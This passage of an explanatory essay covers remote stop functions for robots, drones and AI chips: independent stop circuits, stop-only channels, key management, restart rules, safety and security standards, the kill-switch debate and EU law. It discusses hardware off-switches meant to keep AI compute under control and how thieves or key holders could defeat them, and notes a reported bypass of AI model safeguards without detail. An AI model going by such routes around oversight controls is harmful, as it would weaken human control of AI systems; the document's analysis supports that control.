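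Robots use far more power than implants. The security design IMDfence would add about 1.1 joules to a pacemaker's daily energy use. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a research truck whose desktop processor draws up to 65 watts, so the processor can use that much energy in less than a fiftieth of a second. Saving the battery is a serious reason to keep an implant's security simple, but a poor reason to let a robot accept commands without authentication.

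Easy replacement also spares robot owners the choice the FDA faced with Medtronic's radio link, between leaving patients with a known flaw and having them undergo surgery. The owner of a vulnerable robot can usually leave it switched off until the maker repairs it. But an attack on a robot's server can reach far more machines at once, and robots often go on sale without any reviewer having asked the maker about that risk.

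### A stop circuit outside the main computer

AutoRally is an early published example of a robot with several independent ways to stop. The truck is one-fifth the size of a real one, weighs 22 kg and reaches 90 km/h. Researchers at Georgia Tech built six of them to test self-driving software at the limits of control, where crashes are routine. The operator can halt a truck in three ways:

1. A button on a handheld radio transmitter opens a relay, an electrically controlled switch, which disconnects the throttle signal. The relay also opens if the truck loses power or the radio signal fails.
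2. Another button on the transmitter takes control away from the computer and lets the operator drive.
3. A "runstop" message makes the software on the main computer stop driving. The operator can send it from a laptop over Wi-Fi, or from a separate box whose radio reaches every AutoRally truck in range.

The first two methods bypass the main computer, so they should still work if it has crashed or an attacker has taken it over, but the third depends on that computer. The box also sends its message only five times a second, so a truck at top speed travels five meters between messages.

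Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that AutoRally has no true emergency stop, which would disconnect power from the motor. One would have been too large and expensive, and would have used too much power. The relay interrupts only the throttle signal. That signal also controls the rear brake, so a truck that loses it may coast for some distance.

The rescue robot Athena has a better design, in which a separate circuit board cuts the power to the motors. Buttons wired to that board work even if the board's small processor fails. The radio stop needs this processor but not the two computers that plan the robot's movements. According to Fabian and colleagues, the materials for the whole robot cost just under €60,000, so the remote stop, at less than €90, adds almost nothing to that.

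European drone rules include a similar separation. For some flights, the pilot needs a way to end the flight, and a means of activating it, that are both independent of the automatic flight control, according to *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. In its *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, EASA accepted that a maker might instead prove that no single failure could defeat the containment of the drone, although that proof would need a different procedure.

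Extra stop circuits add parts that can fail, and the wiring determines which faults become more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a relay sticks closed on one stop command in 1,000 and opens by mistake once in ten years. With one relay per robot, a fleet of 200 has about 20 wrongful stops a year. If each robot has two relays that fail independently and either one can cut the power, only one stop command in a million fails, but the fleet has about 40 wrongful stops a year. If both relays must open to cut the power, wrongful stops almost disappear, but about one stop command in 500 fails.

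So the right wiring depends on whether a wrongful stop or a missed one is worse. On a rocket with a crew, an accidental termination would be a disaster, so NASA (2023) recommends designs in which two faults together still can't trigger one and engineers monitor each safeguard. Without monitoring, the first fault can go unnoticed and remove the protection against the next. For most wheeled robots, a few more wrongful stops are acceptable if they mean fewer missed ones. Humanoids are an exception because they fall when a relay cuts their power.

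### A channel that can stop but not steer

The magnet that doctors hold over an implant can suspend treatment but cannot change it. Rockets and large drones have a more drastic equivalent called a flight termination system, which can end a flight but cannot redirect it. In the drone flights covered by EASA's document, ending the flight means forcing the drone down and preventing it from moving sideways under power.

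On March 29, 1999, such a system destroyed a working Global Hawk, a US Air Force surveillance drone. The drone was flying at 41,000 feet over China Lake, California, when it received a termination signal from a test range at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* recounts that the drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data, rolled onto its back and dived into the desert. The crash injured nobody, but the drone had cost $45 million.

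The drone's termination was accidental and involved no attacker. Norris reported that a team at Nellis was testing a termination signal more than 250 km away. According to Flight International (2000), the military coordinated radio frequencies only within each training area, and the drone was high enough to pick up a signal from the next one. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the drone received both necessary commands, one to arm the system and one to destroy the aircraft.

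The Air Force changed its flight procedures within about a year, but secure equipment took much longer. The standard receivers of the time responded to a simple sequence of three audio tones, according to a NASA project manager's presentation, *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011). After the Global Hawk crash and another accidental termination in 2001, NASA and the military developed a system with encrypted commands. It entered service at two test centers in California in March 2010, eleven years after the crash.

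By March 2011, the new system had completed about 40 ground tests and 40 flight tests without a failure. That flight record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. An older US launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Nobody could fly enough missions to measure that directly, so engineers have to estimate it largely from the reliability of the parts.

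Some flight termination systems still don't use encryption. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers US military test ranges, no longer includes one type of unencrypted receiver that used longer tone codes, but it still has test requirements for both tone-based and encrypted receivers.

The standard also covers autonomous systems, in which the vehicle ends its own flight if it breaks preset limits. An attacker then has no radio command to forge, but might still deceive the vehicle's sensors. A delivery robot that halts at the edge of its permitted area works on the same principle. This automatic stop doesn't replace a remote one, because it can't respond to a danger that only a person has noticed.

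A stop-only channel can still injure people. The Global Hawk came down in a restricted area, but over a town it could have killed someone. An attacker can choose when to stop the machine, so a designer has to judge the channel by the worst possible moment for a stop. If stopping is fairly safe even then, as it is for most warehouse carts, limiting the channel to stop commands is very effective. For a drone, the limit mainly keeps an attacker from choosing the target precisely.

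### Separate keys for each machine

Encryption alone might not have saved the Global Hawk. The team at Nellis was preparing for its own Global Hawk flights the following month, so if all the drones had shared one key, the team's test signal would have been valid for any of them. The drone also needed a way to check which commands were meant for it.

Shared credentials caused the same problem in the Hookii lawnmowers, and the remedy is to give each machine its own key, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. But separate keys are useful only if the server also checks what each key is allowed to do, and Shark's cloud service failed to do this for its vacuums.

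If each implant has its own key, an unfamiliar hospital won't have the right one. A warehouse supervisor has a milder version of this problem, since they must be able to stop whichever robot is about to hit someone, and sometimes all of them. Sending each robot its own authenticated command also takes time. If a slow radio needs 20 ms per message, 200 commands take four seconds, and the last robot, moving at 1.5 meters per second, could travel six meters before it receives its command.

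A possible compromise is one key for the whole site that can only stop robots, and separate keys for everything else. If the stop key used public-key cryptography, taking a robot apart would not reveal the private half, which signs commands. Someone who stole that half from the supervisor could stop every robot on the site but couldn't drive any of them.

Keys also get lost, and a supervisor whose only key is missing cannot stop any robots remotely. A keyless stop button on the robot solves this where people can safely reach it. Otherwise, several people need copies of the key, which makes theft more likely.

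### Easy to stop, deliberate to restart

Most implants resume treatment by themselves when the doctor lifts the magnet. This suits patients, who are usually safer with the treatment than without it. A robot should stay stopped, because someone may have stepped in front of it to free a coworker or pick up a dropped part.

Ding and colleagues built a manual reset into their humanoid cell, following the principle of "no automatic restart", which they take from ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, and from the European version of IEC 60204-1. Some research robots follow this principle less strictly. Athena's operator can release the stop with a button on the handheld unit, which has a range of more than 70 meters in the open and about 20 meters with obstacles. At those distances, the operator may not see someone kneeling behind the robot. In AutoRally, the same kind of message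 disables and re-enables self-driving, so releasing the button on the box could set several trucks moving at once. That may be acceptable for a small team on a closed track, but not in a warehouse.

Allowing remote restarts also weakens a stop-only channel. If the same key can stop a robot and cancel the stop, someone who steals the key could restart the robot while a technician is working on it.

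The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, helps to prevent this with a mode selector. A technician can set it to manual, automatic or remote operation and, according to ANSI, the American standards institute, lock it in each position. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the 2025 edition also has a section on local control, remote control and a "single point of control", which is meant to stop two people from commanding the robot from different places at the same time. The standard lets makers use access codes instead of the lockable selector, but codes give weaker protection against remote attackers because they can be stolen and used without physical access to the robot.

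Restarting robots on site takes time. If 200 robots stop and each one takes five minutes to inspect and restart, the work takes almost 17 hours, or more than four hours for a team of four. An attacker who can cause a wrongful stop for a few seconds can therefore disrupt the site for half a working day. That seems acceptable for robots in one building. Robotaxis scattered across a city would take far longer to visit, and leaving them in traffic is dangerous, so their operator has a stronger case for restarting them remotely after checking the cameras.

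### Limits on fleet commands

AutoRally's box can stop six trucks with one button, which is useful if a person walks onto the track. The same design would be dangerous if it controlled hundreds of cars on public roads. A fleet operator can reduce the danger by limiting how many machines one command may affect. NASA's first encrypted termination system, for instance, handled one vehicle per mission. Tow describes a planned successor that would handle five vehicles per mission and two missions at once.

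A limit on which ground robots one command can stop could follow the layout of the site. A supervisor might be able to stop every robot in one building, since a fire or chemical spill could endanger everyone there, but stopping robots in several buildings would need a second person's approval.

Requiring a second person's approval delays an urgent stop. If two managers each answer within a minute 95% of the time, independently of each other, both do so only about 90% of the time, so about one stop in ten would take longer than a minute to approve. A second approval is better suited to commands that are rarely urgent, such as new software for the whole fleet or a mass restart. A mistake in either could harm many people, and an hour's delay usually does no damage.

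The second approval also has to be independent of the first. The Global Hawk needed two commands, but both came from the same range, so the second gave no protection. A second manager's approval would also give no protection if both managers logged in on the same infected computer.

### What the standards do when safety and security conflict

Some of these designs bring safety engineers, who want any worker to be able to stop a robot immediately, into conflict with security engineers, who want to know who is sending the command.

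The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety, according to The Robot Report. ELE Times reports that the standard now requires an assessment of security risks and refers designers to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074. That specification, *Safety of machinery* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2023), deals with attacks that could disable a machine's safety controls. It relies on IEC 62443, a large series of security standards for industrial control systems.

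These references cover an attacker who interferes with the stop, but they are less useful when a security measure blocks a legitimate stop. IEC 62443 covers availability, which IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* describes as keeping essential control functions running. Locking a supervisor out of the emergency stop after three wrong passwords would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

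For other conflicts, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) offers a procedure in which safety and security specialists each assess their own risks, then combine the results in a higher-level joint assessment that analyzes the tradeoffs. This is sensible because the right answer for a caged robot arm may be wrong for a drone. But it leaves the difficult judgment to the company, so two companies with the same robot could reach opposite conclusions.

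A product can meet a demanding safety standard and still accept a forged command, because some safety standards don't cover security. The OPC Foundation, an industry group, states that its specification for safety messages between machines sets no security requirements, and that whoever builds the final system must analyze the threats under IEC 62443. A European standard for ending drone flights requires the termination system to be independent of the drone's other systems but excludes IT security, according to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

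Many robots also fall outside ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer, medical, military and police robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. The standard probably would not have covered the humanoid that danced too close to a restaurant table, even though diners know less about stopping a robot than factory workers do.

Owners can still apply IEC 62443 to such machines themselves. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the CIIRC research institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, recommends this for the Unitree G1. The owner puts the robot in a separate network zone with no direct internet access, blocks all traffic except what the robot needs, and sends approved traffic through a server that authenticates it. The owner also records who connects to the robot and which commands it receives.

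This would stop many of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on robots, but not an attack over Bluetooth. A stop command from the maker's cloud would also have to pass through the authenticating server, and would fail if that server were down. Keeping the robot completely offline would remove the cloud stop, along with software updates and some of the maker's apps. An owner who isolates a robot therefore needs a stop channel inside the same zone or, better, a separate radio that doesn't use the network.

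### What a stop-only channel is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the power of a channel matters. A company has 200 robots and four dangerous events a year, each costing $50,000. A remote stop would prevent half of them, which saves

4 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $100,000 a year.

There is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the key and uses it. If the channel can only stop the robots, the thief halts all of them once, at a cost of $40,000. The average loss is

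0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000 a year.

If the channel can also steer the robots, the thief can drive them into people and equipment, with $5 million at stake. The average loss is then

0.05 × $5,000,000 = $250,000 a year.

The stop-only channel leaves the company $98,000 a year better off, while the channel that can steer leaves it $150,000 worse off. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

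| Changed assumption | Stop-only channel | Channel that can also steer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$98,000 | −$150,000 |
| The yearly chance of a stolen key is 1% | +$99,600 | +$50,000 |
| The remote stop prevents only a tenth of the events | +$18,000 | −$230,000 |
| Halting all the robots costs $3 million | −$50,000 | −$150,000 |
| Every robot also stops needlessly once every two weeks, at $20 a time | −$6,000 | −$254,000 |

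The channel that can steer becomes worthwhile if the chance of theft falls below 2% a year. It could also be worthwhile if steering has other uses, such as moving stranded robots out of the way, but steering would have to be worth more than $248,000 a year to make this channel better than the stop-only one.

The stop-only channel is not worthwhile if a malicious halt costs more than $2 million. A loss that large is unlikely in a warehouse but quite possible if 200 cars halt at rush hour. Ordinary faults are a more likely problem. A badly tuned heartbeat signal that stops each robot every two weeks would wipe out the savings.

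Requiring a second approval could make steering much safer. If a thief needed two keys, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% a year, and the average loss would fall to $12,500. But the two keys may be on the same network. If more than 40% of thefts exposed both keys, the channel would again cost more than it saved.

The example also shows why a company can afford to give a stop-only key to many people. Suppose ten supervisors each have a copy, and each copy has a 5% chance of theft. The chance that someone steals at least one is

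1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the company suffers at most one attack a year, the average loss rises to about $16,000, still well below the savings. With ten copies of a key that allows steering, the loss would be about $2 million. Wider access also makes it more likely that someone can stop the robot in time, so the share of events prevented might rise above half.

These averages don't show how uneven the losses would be. A 5% yearly chance of theft amounts to a 64% chance of at least one theft over 20 years, and a small company might survive a $40,000 loss but not a $5 million one. The calculation also counts injuries only as costs to the company, although workers and bystanders bear much of the harm.

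The comparison assumes the company can choose whether its robots have a channel for steering them. Owners whose robots already receive software through the maker's cloud face the larger risk with or without a remote stop. For them, a separate stop-only channel adds only about $2,000 a year in expected losses.

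## Is a manufacturer's remote stop a backdoor?

The company in that calculation held its own stop keys, but often the maker also holds one or can stop the machine through its software update channel. Critics argue that any remote stop kept by a maker or a government is a weakness that others will eventually find. Supporters reply that a disclosed, limited and logged function is different from a hidden one.

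If a backdoor is a way around a system's normal access controls, then a documented remote stop that passes the same checks as every other command is not a backdoor. But owners rarely choose those checks, and documenting the stop doesn't prevent a thief from stealing the key to it. The most detailed arguments on this question are about AI chips, some of which also run robots and self-driving cars.

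### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips. Nvidia's chief security officer responded in August with a public statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the chips contain kill switches and argues that they never should.

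Nvidia's chips are in hospital scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, so anyone who gained control of a built-in kill switch could do great damage. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can shut a system down, but a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Owners also couldn't remove a switch wired into the hardware. Nvidia compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

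Nvidia had commercial reasons to reassure its Chinese customers and to discourage American lawmakers from requiring such switches. Those reasons don't make its argument wrong, but Nvidia conflates controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" with controls that the user can't turn off. It accepts features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. By that standard, a warehouse's own remote stop is acceptable, and so is a manufacturer's if the owner can disable it.

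Carmakers already sell something close to the dealer's parking brake. General Motors has long advertised Stolen Vehicle Slowdown. After an owner reports a theft, police who have the car in sight can ask the company to reduce the car's engine power gradually. The function is public, and owners can decline it. It slows the car instead of halting it abruptly, and someone on the scene must judge whether slowing is safe. These limits answer much of Nvidia's objection, but General Motors still has to guard the system that sends the command.

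### Does the argument against police access apply?

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned it.

In *Keys Under Doormats*, fifteen computer scientists and security experts considered renewed requests from police in the United States and Britain for access to encrypted messages (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They concluded that such access would seriously weaken security for everyone. Some of their objections apply to remote stops more than others do, because halting a machine is a different power from reading messages.

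| Objection to police access | Does it apply to a remote stop? |
|---|---|
| Services would have to keep keys that they now delete right after use | No. Authenticating commands is already good practice |
| The extra complexity would create new flaws | A little for a separate stop circuit, much more for a stop built into a cloud service |
| Police would use the access secretly, which makes it hard to test | Mostly not. People notice when a machine stops |
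| Stored keys would attract attackers | Yes. One stolen key could halt many machines |
| Police want access quickly, so nobody could keep the keys offline or split them among several holders | Yes, for emergencies. Less so for a planned recall |
| Other governments would demand the same access | Yes |

A stolen decryption key may also expose years of messages, and nobody can reverse that exposure. If a manufacturer notices that a stop key has been stolen, it can replace the key and restart the robots, although it can't undo a crash the shutdown caused.

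Some evidence supports the objection about stored keys. Abelson and colleagues report that Chinese agents broke into Google's systems and read its database of surveillance targets. They also say that, in a small number of cases, governments and others had exploited weaknesses linked to the access rules for telephone networks. None of these cases involved a stop function, but they show that one authority can end up using access built for another.

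The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a maker can guard one key to a large fleet indefinitely, though it doesn't prove that every remote stop is a backdoor. Abelson and colleagues wanted anyone proposing access to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that experts could look for weaknesses. Makers of remote stops could do the same.

### Off-switches for AI chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published a design of this kind. It aims to stop thieves or smugglers from using large numbers of advanced AI chips. Such people would keep the chips offline, where no stop command could reach them, so each chip needs regular permission to keep working:

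1. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential part of its work and starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. A block increases its allowance only when it receives a license that an authorizer, such as a regulator, has signed for the block's current nonce, the kind of single-use number that the FDA suggests against copied commands.
3. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's results become useless.

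A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100 chip. The chip stores only a public key, so taking it apart reveals nothing that could be used to create a license.

A signed license that expires is a heartbeat with a much longer time limit, and it changes what an attacker gains. An attacker who steals the signing key can keep chips running without permission, and one who destroys every copy of it permanently disables all the chips. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licenses that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop all the chips at once.

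Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. Suppose, with invented figures, that each keyholder has a 1% chance a year of having the key stolen and a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that approval fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 5% |
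| Both of two holders | 0.01% | 10% |
| Any two of three holders | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three holders | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring approval from any two of three holders is better than relying on a single holder, because no holder can order a remote stop alone and one holder's absence can't block it. As with any second approval, this works only if the holders are independent and there is time to ask them.

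Involving people in every license would also be hard. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to sign them automatically, using keys that are always available, which is the situation Abelson and colleagues warned about. The key for an ordinary stop command can stay offline until someone needs it.

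No such chip exists yet. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to control AI hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judged that off-switches still need research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) want governments to be able to halt AI development, but in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* they also judge that controls built into chips lack even working prototypes.

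*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full kill switch is too drastic, because not every threat requires a halt and a halt would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows the AI by degrees instead. That could suit a robot too, as long as slowing the chip doesn't also delay the software that keeps the robot upright.

### A rule about location, not shutdown

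The American dispute has so far been mainly about locating chips, not shutting them down. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, while location software would be transparent, under the owner's control and unable to affect the chip's work.

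That is a reasonable distinction, but the group goes too far in saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says only that nothing in it directs the government to require one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which warns that the tracking could create new vulnerabilities, noted that the bill it examined would have had officials assess whether to add a kill switch later. A function that is disclosed and limited when people accept it can therefore gain new powers afterward.

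According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its software to show where each chip is. The software reports a chip's location and identity, so requiring it doesn't contradict Nvidia's rejection of kill switches. But in 2025 Nvidia had argued that such software was harmless partly because customers could choose whether to use it, and these companies no longer have that choice.

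### Buses, tractors and a vacuum cleaner

The argument over chips is about switches that nobody has built, but in three other cases people had to work out what a manufacturer could already do remotely.

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, Norway, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. VDL's bus could not receive updates remotely.

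The test showed that Yutong had access, and Ruter inferred that Yutong could use it to stop a bus. Ruter doesn't describe anyone stopping a bus this way, or a function built to do so. News reports made the finding sound stronger. Fortune (2025) wrote of the buses that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrs-praxis, mocked the affair as a "cyberbus thriller".

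Ruter's inference is sound, though, and it applies to most machines that a maker can update remotely, even if nobody designed a stop function. A ban on kill switches that still allowed such updates would change little. The Dutch bus avoids the problem, but somebody has to connect to each bus in person to fix a flaw.

Ruter chose a compromise that lets Yutong keep repairing the bus but gives Ruter final control over remote access. The bus has only one connection between the outside world and its critical systems, so it is easy to isolate. Ruter is adding a way to cut that connection and to delay incoming updates so that it can inspect them first.

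In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of it traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves reportedly could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN attributed this account to an unnamed contact, and it was unclear whether the dealer or John Deere had sent the command. The contact also said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock.

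Many people welcomed the news. But a farmer who buys such a machine relies on the manufacturer never to use the same power against him, whether by mistake, in a payment dispute or on a government's orders.

In 2025, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan wrote that his iLife robot vacuum stopped working after he blocked it from sending data to the manufacturer. It ran normally at the service center, then failed again at home. He took it apart and found a record that he interpreted as a remote command to disable it. He then reversed a change in its software and got it running again.

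His repair is good evidence that a software change, not a broken part, had stopped the vacuum, but weaker evidence that the maker meant to punish him. A vacuum that failed whenever it couldn't reach its server would also have worked at the service center and stopped at home. The record of a command counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show whether a person or an automatic process sent it, or why. Either way, the owner had to take the machine apart to learn that anyone could disable it. He would have had much less to guess if the maker had disclosed the function and told him each time it was used.

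The tractor lock and a safety stop also have different purposes. A safety stop normally serves whoever is responsible for the machine, so that person can control the stop, check its records and disable it. A lock against thieves, like an off-switch for smuggled chips, has to work against the person who has the equipment. The lock can't be under that person's control, so Nvidia's objection fully applies to it. A maker that offers both should keep them separate so that owners can refuse the lock without losing the safety stop.

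### Who should be able to stop a robot?

Perez argues that a stop needs a switch, someone with the authority to use it, and rules about what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. The people who could hold the power to stop a robot differ a good deal in these respects.

| Holder | What they can know | How fast they can act | How they could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The danger in front of them, but little about the machine | Almost at once with a button | Pranks, usually on one machine |
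| Owner | What the machine is for, but often not what it is doing now | Seconds if at hand, hours if away | Stopping a machine that others rely on, such as a tenant or patient |
| Operator (whoever supervises the machine at work) | Its task, its surroundings and often its camera images | Seconds, unless many machines need help at once | Halting a site in a labor dispute, or ignoring a danger to avoid delay |
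| Maker | Faults that appear across many machines, but seldom who is standing next to one | Minutes for one machine, possibly seconds for a prepared fleet command | Pressure over payments, repairs or data, on every machine it has sold |
| Emergency services | The wider emergency, but not how each model behaves when it stops | Seconds on the scene, minutes through a call center | Stopping people without good cause |
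| Government | Threats that others can't see, but little about a particular machine | Usually hours or days | Political pressure, censorship or sabotage abroad |

The people who can act fastest generally know most about the immediate danger and can do the least damage. A bystander can see a child behind the robot, while the maker may not learn of an accident until the next day. This supports giving everyone nearby access to a stop button and giving the operator a remote stop, with few conditions on using either.

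If robots in five cities fall over after the same update, each operator sees one accident, and only the maker is in a position to see the pattern. That is a good reason for the maker to be able to halt every robot of a model. It rarely needs to do so within seconds, so there is usually time for a second approval, a warning to operators and a public record. The maker could also ask operators to stop the robots themselves, and use its own command only when they can't be reached or don't respond.

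Firefighters and police need something simpler, such as a marked control on the vehicle that stops it and lets a crew push it aside. During the San Francisco blackout, stopped robotaxis blocked their way, and they needed to move the cars. A control on the vehicle would let them do that without giving every police force remote access to every car. For a moving vehicle, the General Motors arrangement is a fair model, because the officer decides whether to stop the car and the company sends the command.

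A government has the weakest case for holding its own key, because it can order an operator or maker to stop machines, which leaves a second party able to question and record the order. This is slower, and the order may fail if the company is hostile or out of reach. Perez favors a public emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, along with a duty to maintain the means of stopping them at several points. For robots, being able to stop them at several points seems more valuable than adding a government key, since no single holder can then prevent every necessary stop.

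### When the maker fails, is sold or takes orders from a state

A robot may outlast the company that made it. If the remote stop depends on a command from the company, it no longer works once the company's servers shut down, and the robot keeps running. If the robot needs regular permission to run, as in Petrie's design, it stops permanently when that permission is no longer renewed.

Ordinary dependence on a cloud service can have the same effect. In December 2024, the company behind Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working because they relied on its servers. It later released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computers. Owners shouldn't have to rely on a failing company to do this. A maker could write the software in advance and leave it with an independent party, who would release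 it if the service ended.

A sale is less visible because everything keeps working while the keys pass to a new owner. In December 2025, iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum, filed for bankruptcy under a plan that would transfer it to its Chinese manufacturer, Picea. Nothing suggests that Picea meant to misuse its new position, but customers who had chosen an American company had no say in who would control its servers next. A contract could require the seller to tell robot owners about the transfer and let them replace or cancel the maker's key.

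A maker's government can also change the rules, even if the maker stays the same. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. Full access returned on July 1.

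People use these models over the internet, and nobody was standing next to a machine when they went offline. A similar order to a robot maker could halt delivery carts, hospital robots and cars together if the maker couldn't tell them apart. The ability to stop a small group of machines therefore matters, even if the maker never expects to use it. A safe way to stop them also matters, because an official may not know that some of them are in traffic.

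Foreign buyers have to consider this risk before any order is issued. Ansari thinks the main objection to remotely disabling chips is political, because whoever holds the power could use it as leverage over other countries. Some proposals would share the power among several governments, but nobody has worked out the details. Norway has the same concern about Chinese buses as a Chinese customer has about American chips. A promise from the maker can't settle either concern, because the maker's own government may overrule it.

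A control that the buyer operates is more reliable. Ruter's plan to isolate its buses would block unwanted commands whether they came from Yutong, a government or an intruder in Yutong's systems. But it would also block a warning from Yutong that a battery was about to catch fire, so Ruter would need another way to receive the warning and someone to stop the bus.

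## What do laws require of a stop function and its security?

Ruter is protecting its buses voluntarily. A law could require similar protection for every machine, but it would have to settle whether someone must be able to stop the machine and whether its maker must protect the stop function from misuse. Most AI laws that deal with stopping settle only the first question. A European Union (EU) law on machinery covers both, but in December 2026 it is still a few weeks from taking effect.

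### The stop button in Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behavior, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

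EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but these two articles do not apply yet. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law adopted in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The Omnibus made a bigger change for robots. Articles 14 and 15 will no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, in time to apply by August 2, 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the new law, describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. That fairly describes the intention, but what a robot's stop button has to do will depend on how the Commission words the requirements.

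The relocated rules will also cover a robot only if its AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. A model that plans a humanoid's movements may well count as a safety component, because people could be endangered if it failed. A model that only makes a robot more convenient or efficient does not count.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

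From January 20, 2027, new consumer and industrial machines will have to meet the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Until then, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, they must comply with a 2006 directive. The directive requires most machines to have an emergency stop and remote-controlled machines to stop when they lose their signal, but it does not mention attackers.

The Regulation keeps those requirements and adds rules for machines that move around on their own:

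- The emergency stop must be easy to see and reach, work in every operating mode, and end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".
- Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. It may only permit a restart.
- A remote-controlled machine must halt by itself if it receives no valid signal within a set time. This makes a heartbeat compulsory.
- "Where relevant", an autonomous mobile machine must have a function that lets a supervisor stop it from a distance.

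The Regulation requires a machine to cut off the energy to its motors after a normal stop, which would make a standing humanoid fall. However, it also allows a stop that leaves the power on for operational reasons, as long as the machine monitors and maintains its stopped state. An emergency stop may trigger protective movements, which could include putting a raised foot down. Together, these provisions seem to permit the balanced standstill in the Siemens cell.

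The Regulation also allows a maker to fall short of an objective that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, but the maker must come as close as possible. A company could use this to argue for selling humanoids before anyone can certify how they stop.

The security rules are new and require control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A remote-controlled machine may respond only to the control units intended for it, which in practice calls for authentication.

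The Regulation does not require encryption or any other specific technique, but a maker would find it hard to show that a robot meets these rules if it had a flaw like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth setup, which let a stranger nearby take over a robot.

### A warehouse humanoid that the cloud can stop

If a warehouse in Germany buys a humanoid robot that its maker can stop through a cloud service, the rules that apply depend on when the maker sells it.

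| Rules | Must the robot have a stop? | Must the maker protect the stop? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive of 2006 | Yes | Not against attackers | Until January 19, 2027 |
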